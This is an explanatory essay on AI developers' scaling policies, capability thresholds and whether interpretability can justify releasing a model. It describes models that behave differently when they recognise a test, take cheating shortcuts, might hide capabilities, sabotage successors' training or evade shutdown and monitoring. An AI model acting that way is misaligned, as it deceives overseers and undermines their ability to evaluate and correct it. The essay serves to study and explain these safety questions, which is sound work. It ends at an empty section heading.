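# Safety levels in AI scaling policies, and whether interpretability tests can justify releasing a model

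## Background: scaling policies and looking inside a model

A scaling policy sets out in advance which safeguards an AI developer will put in place, and what evidence it will require, as its models become more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by 2024. These policies inform decisions about whether to release a model. Even if a very capable model has behaved well in every test, someone must judge whether that is enough to justify release. If it is not, the developer may offer evidence from the computation inside the model, and the same person must judge whether that evidence is enough. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that its higher safety levels might require such evidence.

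### The if-then form

Scaling policies share a conditional form. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Its example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could offer this model only in ways that prevent even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer would also have to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

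Such commitments appeal partly because people can agree on the condition while disagreeing about the date. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same commitment, and the sceptic has to do little beyond the testing. Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, gave another reason in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*. He argued that general progress in AI is predictable but the arrival of a particular skill is not, as if each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power. A rule tied to what a model can do handles this unpredictability better than a rule tied to a date.

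Developers applied the pattern differently. In 2024 OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk areas, and could deploy only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement. Anthropic attached a set of safeguards to each of its levels. The commitments were voluntary, though *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

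### The biosafety analogy and where it breaks

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous biological materials. Under those levels, a laboratory needs little special equipment to handle harmless bacteria but needs sealed suits and airlocks to handle Ebola virus. Anthropic (2023) required nothing for ASL-1 systems, such as a chess program, and mostly current good practice for ASL-2, where it placed its own Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level, and it required much stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

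Anthropic pointed out that the analogy with biosafety fails at the highest levels. Researchers can culture the most dangerous pathogens and study how they spread, but nobody had built the AI systems that the highest AI levels covered. Anthropic compared the exercise to building an aeroplane while flying it. It therefore defined only the next level in detail and promised to define each later level before its models reached it.

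In practice the later levels stayed largely undefined. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses ASLs to name the protections on existing models, but for future capabilities Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Someone reviewing a frontier model therefore has to weigh an argument, and know what kind of evidence could support each part of it, rather than check a list of controls as a biosafety inspector can.

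### Three questions that need different evidence

A release decision depends on what the model can do (capability), whether the safeguards hold against people who want to misuse it (safeguards), and what the model itself tends to do (propensity). It helps to separate these questions because evidence about one can be nearly useless for another.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already assessed a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. Its ASL-3 threshold concerned the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. It disregarded any training to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who stole the model could probably undo that training for less than one percent of what the model cost to train. Before deployment, experts had to attack the model with all its protections switched on, which developers call red-teaming, and the model passed only if they failed to get seriously dangerous help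 from it. A model with a dangerous capability can therefore still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough.

Propensity becomes relevant when no malicious user is involved. Anthropic warned in 2023 that autonomous systems might act against their designers' intent even if nobody meant to misuse them. In its current policy, it describes a more specific worry, that an AI system could sabotage the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety, if people inside an AI company rely on it heavily. Anthropic lists evidence that could support an argument against this, including evidence that models lack the *ability* to carry out such sabotage unnoticed and, separately, evidence that they lack the *propensity* to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction, with one claim about models' covert capabilities and another about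 severe misalignment (goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend) that the company doesn't know about.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, bears mostly on propensity, because capabilities and safeguards can be tested directly. If a model writes a working exploit, it can write exploits, and nobody needs to know how it did so. Developers can test safeguards by attacking them. Interpretability might still help a little with both. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes that it will one day let developers block jailbreaks systematically and map a model's dangerous knowledge. Capability tests also depend on the model trying its best. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might conceal what it can do, in which case testing its capabilities would also require judging whether it is inclined to hide them.

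Assessing a model's propensities requires knowing why it behaves as it does, and its outputs may not reveal the reason. Suppose two models give the same honest answers throughout a test, but one would give them anywhere and the other gives them because it has worked out that someone is checking. A reviewer who sees only the transcripts cannot tell the two apart. Amodei compares judging a model by its outputs to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where how they answer may reveal something but the method is clearly unreliable.

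### Why good behaviour in tests may not settle propensity

Testing can miss a fault that appears only in response to rare questions. A task in the appendix to Anthropic's 2023 policy, meant to test autonomous skill, provides an example. An AI agent had to retrain a small open model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was and otherwise behave much as before. A reviewer who asked the retrained model only about presidents and arithmetic would find nothing wrong with it.

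Even a large number of tests can miss a rare fault. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. More generally, if *n* independent tests find no faults, we can rule out only fault rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million real conversations. Even this weak bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, so it doesn't cover faults whose triggers no tester has thought of.

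The sample is even less reliable if a model can tell tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which four models from 2025 played research assistants inside an AI company and were given safety research to do. The researchers looked for sabotage and confirmed none. But when the models reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

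The team had worked hard to make its simulated sessions realistic, and on ordinary coding tasks the models could barely distinguish them from real ones. The sabotage scenarios still stood out. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that some of the most important risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test. They also grant that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping notice, or that waits for some other trigger.

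Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Results from late 2026 support this. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, against 5% to 24% in real use, and they did worse in the test by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their performance seems to have depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when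 they guessed its aim correctly, but in only 23% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so the direction of the performance gap between them is more reliable than its exact size.

Researchers have also observed the more familiar danger, that a model behaves better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely reacted to the same line (57% against 53%). The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting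 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are in a test. A reviewer therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test results, since neither the size nor the sign of the error is known beforehand. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

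A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement that Anthropic made on Claude Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

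### The vocabulary of looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal activity and structure to learn how it computes its outputs. In an example from Amodei's essay, someone asks a model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the model answers "Austin".

The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called **activations**. A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place, a topic or an intention. In the Dallas case, Anthropic's researchers saw a "Dallas" feature set off a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" led to "Austin", although the word Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. Activations can therefore contain a step that the output leaves out, which is why they appeal to researchers studying propensity.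 In a different conversation, the missing step might be a conclusion that the model is being tested.

Features are hard to find because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, a second network called a **sparse autoencoder** rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the Dallas question, it might return "Texas", "capital city" and a handful of others. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model.

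A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would collect activations from many questions, label each by whether the question involves Texas, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. In all six models studied, the probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

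**Steering** addresses that by changing the activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. If a researcher replaced the "Texas" pattern with one for California and the answer changed to "Sacramento", that would be good evidence that the model relied on the pattern. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

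To find out whether any such method detects what a reviewer cares about, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. A **model organism** is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. For example, it might answer "Houston" to the Dallas question whenever a particular phrase comes before it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a more relevant one, which behaved differently when it recognised a test. They then steered its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

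All these methods need **white-box access**, meaning access to a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. Outside reviewers often have much less access. For their sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5. Written reasoning is itself an output, and it may be incomplete.

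## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold is an ability, described in a scaling policy, that calls for stronger safeguards or evidence. The policy changes what a developer does only once someone decides that a model has reached the threshold. The table gives the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI grades a capability as High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented one.

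| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (critical capability levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | *Non-novel:* significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *Novel:* can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. | *High:* gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human help. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
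| Cyberattacks | None | *High:* automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets from start to finish, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
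| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. | *High:* is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. *Critical:* is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. | *Acceleration:* its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. *Automation:* could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. |
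| Misalignment | People rely on the system heavily and give it wide access, and it is capable enough that sabotage leading to higher odds of a global catastrophe is plausible. | None; OpenAI studies related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as "research categories". | Has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out its undermining human control. |
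| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale. |

Most of these definitions describe what people could do with a model, or what would follow from its use, so a test score alone cannot show whether a model meets them. Anthropic's misalignment threshold also depends on where the model is used. A model that is harmless as a chat assistant could cross it once an AI company relies on it to help train and evaluate its successors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but acknowledges an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to warrant one.

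### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability would lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm much as Anthropic defined a catastrophe in 2023. It closely tracks a capability only if the route to harm is plausible, the capability is measurable, and the harm is severe, was not achievable with the tools of 2021, and would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Its threat model for biological weapons has five stages, from the initial idea to release. Domain experts write test questions about these stages, for example on how to troubleshoot a laboratory process.

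The tests have to measure what a determined adversary could get out of the model, which may be much more than an ordinary user sees. Developers call this elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). If the company plans to release the weights, it should also retrain the model for the dangerous task, as an adversary would.

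A test that elicits an ability shows that the model has it, but a failed test may only show that the testers did not try hard enough, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A 2024 review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations in the first year under its own policy had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The review concluded that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. If a model might be holding back deliberately, OpenAI would either find a way to overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities.

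OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold and needs closer review. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews the results along with anything that affects their reliability. The group then uses its judgement to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies with human participants. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations.

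The developer also needs a margin because the model will improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests were meant to give warning while a dangerous model would still require about six times as much effective compute. But Anthropic found that it could not predict the growth of abilities that precisely, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. Since 2024 it has relied on informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

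### Why fixed tests gave way to an argument

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to specify in advance the tests that would show whether a model had reached the next level. In October 2024 it replaced this rule with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests written beforehand could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. It also reasoned that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it considered stronger, and then acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

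This shifted the burden of proof to the developer. A model that failed the fixed tests had counted as safe for the time being, but an affirmative case required Anthropic to use all its evidence to show that a model was far from the threshold. Gaps in the evidence therefore became a problem for Anthropic. The change also meant that nobody outside the company could check the result against a number.

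The same revision changed what "ASL" meant. ASL-3 had referred both to a class of dangerous models and to the protections they needed. It now referred only to the protections, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. A model could therefore cross the threshold for weapons but not the one for AI research, and Anthropic could choose safeguards to match. In March 2025 the company also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

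Under one of its original thresholds, Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could replicate itself and survive autonomously. By 2024 it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had set, called for ASL-3, so it changed the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds. It could also deploy one that had passed a threshold if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that stronger ones were unnecessary.

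Anthropic announced that it had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for giving people with basic technical training help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. In one of its trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4 and activated ASL-3 as a precaution while it studied the model further.

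The reasoning depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If the safeguards are unnecessary, Anthropic has wasted money and blocked some harmless biology questions. If it leaves them off and the model is dangerous, it cannot take back the help the model has given or recover stolen weights. Let *C* be the burden of the safeguards and *L* the harm from leaving them off a dangerous model. Activating them is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds *C*/*L*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a probability of 0.1 percent is enough. An inconclusive test can therefore justify activating the safeguards even though it cannot establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

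This works only if the safeguards exist and are reliable. Anthropic had classifiers ready to screen conversations for weapons-related content, along with tighter controls on access and security. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a finding that was hard to make

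The next difficult threshold was Anthropic's AI R&D-4, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, the company had to produce an affirmative case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The respondents knew the job, but they were few, worked for the developer, and had to imagine what better tools would do.

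When Anthropic had a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4, it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. With Claude Opus 4.6, it kept to its finding that the model had not. This is probably because ASL-3 consisted mostly of filters and security measures, which a company can install, whereas AI R&D-4 required an argument about the model's goals, which is much harder to produce. As a partial precaution, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report made it less important that the determination be right.

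Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded more broadly that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the report's argument, so the risk could still have been very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

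### What counts as automated AI research

Anthropic's current policy has a single threshold for automated R&D, which a developer can meet in either of two ways. It has no lower, entry-level threshold.

One criterion, substitution, is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean no more than five times the cost of the staff.

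The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. That pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

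In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold effective scaleup. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

This standard is demanding if AI speeds up only the algorithms. Computing power would still grow threefold, so better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27 in one year. That equals three years of algorithmic progress at the usual threefold annual rate. Doubling every researcher's productivity might fall well short of that, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double research progress.

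Anthropic has had to clarify the definition twice. Its February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the overall rate. In July it considered a case in which progress without AI help would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI tools made up the loss. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress compared with having no AI help, but the actual pace would not have changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both clarifications made sense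 given that purpose, and both adopted the reading that is harder to meet.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher still on this measure. It requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speedup over 2024, so a company progressing at twice its old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's.

### Saturated tests and a threshold met by forecast

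According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by the summer of 2026, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Low scores used to be good evidence that a model was far from the threshold, but high scores do not show that it has crossed, because a set of bounded tasks is easier than running a research programme. The tests therefore stop being informative when models may be close to the threshold. Anthropic's Risk Report itself still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, also describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

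The evidence therefore shifted from tests of a model to measurements of AI's effect on the company developing it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company considered its research significantly faster with AI but did not believe its pace had doubled. METR, which had access to a private version of the Risk Report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking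 that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

A broader METR investigation in the autumn reached nearly the same conclusion. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes values below and above 2, so the benchmark scores don't establish whether the pace has doubled. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

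Outsiders have trouble choosing between these readings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

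On November 2, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach the threshold, but it designated no current model as exceeding it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In a further amendment on November 10, Zinner reports, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, gave Anthropic's uncertain assessment that this particular model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes.

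There is a good case for letting a forecast count, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic admitted in the November 2 filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. A developer that waited for proof would therefore apply its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder to examine than a test result. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

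### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

Cyber capabilities are easier to assess because a model can demonstrate them by breaking into a computer system. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. As Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions without confirming that the model had crossed the threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

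On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction (*Path to Astra*). Astra became the first model that OpenAI had designated Critical. OpenAI made this finding itself, though it had said in August that it would also work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

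### Are the thresholds too vague to bind?

A threshold can constrain a developer only if someone can show that the developer's model has crossed it. Critics doubt that this is possible for many of these thresholds. The definitions depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "plausible", and the company that wrote them also runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the definitions.

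Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That may well be right, but the timing made it hard to tell whether Anthropic had improved its threat model or chosen a more convenient one. Two weeks after Anthropic said AI R&D-4 was hard to rule out, it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version doesn't include AI R&D-4. Mowshowitz complains that in its August Risk Report, Anthropic concedes versions of several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

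OpenAI's definitions are somewhat more concrete, but it left open what would happen once a model met them. Its 2025 framework called for halting development of any Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra was already near the Critical threshold.

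Developers reply that detailed criteria would be falsely precise. Anthropic maintains that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that flexibility lets developers use better tests as they appear. But AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

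The reply is convincing about tests. Anthropic's research evaluations saturated within three years, and a policy built around fixed scores would have become outdated just as quickly. The reply is weaker as a defence of leaving the decision with the developer, since vague wording does far less damage when someone independent applies it. Still, developers have not always used the vagueness in their own favour. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without finding that a threshold had been crossed, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra weeks before it made such a finding. The problem is worst for automated R&D, where honest people can disagree about whether a model estimated at 1.9 has crossed a threshold of 2. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds there. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold, but by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came close to it, Anthropic could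 no longer measure it with any confidence.

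## What developers require at the highest level

Once a model crosses what its developer judges to be the highest threshold, the developer has to show that going ahead is safe enough. Anthropic's view of the evidence needed has changed considerably since 2023, when it suggested that the evidence might have to come from the model's internal workings. It now plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments (tests of what a model tends to do), and it separately recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety. It has never required a model to pass an interpretability test before release.

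### What Anthropic said in 2023

When Anthropic announced its scaling policy in September 2023, it had not yet written the measures for ASL-4, but said they "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today". Its example was using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". This claim is fairly narrow, since it covers only certain behaviours and calls them only unlikely, so a developer could in principle support it without understanding the whole model. But because the claim is that something is absent, a researcher who finds no trace of a plan to disable monitoring also has to show that the search would have found one if it existed.

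The policy itself has a section called "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher". Anthropic guessed that a model would belong at ASL-4 if it met one or more of three conditions. AI models might have become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The model might be able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might give a malicious AI programme a massive boost. For such models Anthropic sketched five demands:

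- Security that would make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself.
- Enough progress in "the science of interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to make an "affirmative case" that models will not, on their own initiative, try to strategically undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.
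- Evaluations that take into account whether the model could systematically undermine the evaluation, if it had reason to.
- Automated monitoring of all use, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or alter training runs. An alarm should trigger a shutdown, and red-teaming should confirm that models cannot do harm quickly enough to evade detection.
- External audits of all these measures.

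Interpretability appears only in the second demand, alongside alignment training and evaluations. Anthropic did not specify how much each had to contribute, so a case based mostly on evaluations might have been enough. But the demand was strict in that it concerned what a model would *attempt*, so safeguards that made a hostile model's attempts fail would not have satisfied it.

Six weeks later, at the AI Safety Summit in the UK, Amodei said that making the affirmative case at ASL-4 would likely require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model." This went further than the written policy, which had treated interpretability as one of three contributions to the case.

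All of these statements were forecasts. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version, and acknowledged that, at the time, nobody could generally provide affirmative evidence that a model was safe. The forecasts mattered because the policy also committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to meet the safety requirements. If ASL-4 had come to require a mechanistic demonstration and nobody could produce one, Anthropic would have had to stop. The company considered this a merit of the system, since it would have to solve the safety problems before scaling further.

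### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic planned to replace these guesses with a real definition. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, and to write the ASL-4 safety measures, by the time it reached ASL-3. If tests showed that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. Containment measures are the protections needed merely to possess a model, such as defences against theft.

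Anthropic withdrew the promise on March 31, 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy. It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. It would specify the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. Anthropic could therefore specify safeguards immediately before they were needed, instead of one full level earlier.

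Seven weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. By then it had described capabilities that would call for ASL-4, such as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. But it had left the description of ASL-4 protections for a future update. Anthropic had changed the rule before the launch, so it did not break a rule that was in force. It also never wrote the document that would have contained an interpretability requirement.

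### The affirmative case for AI R&D-4

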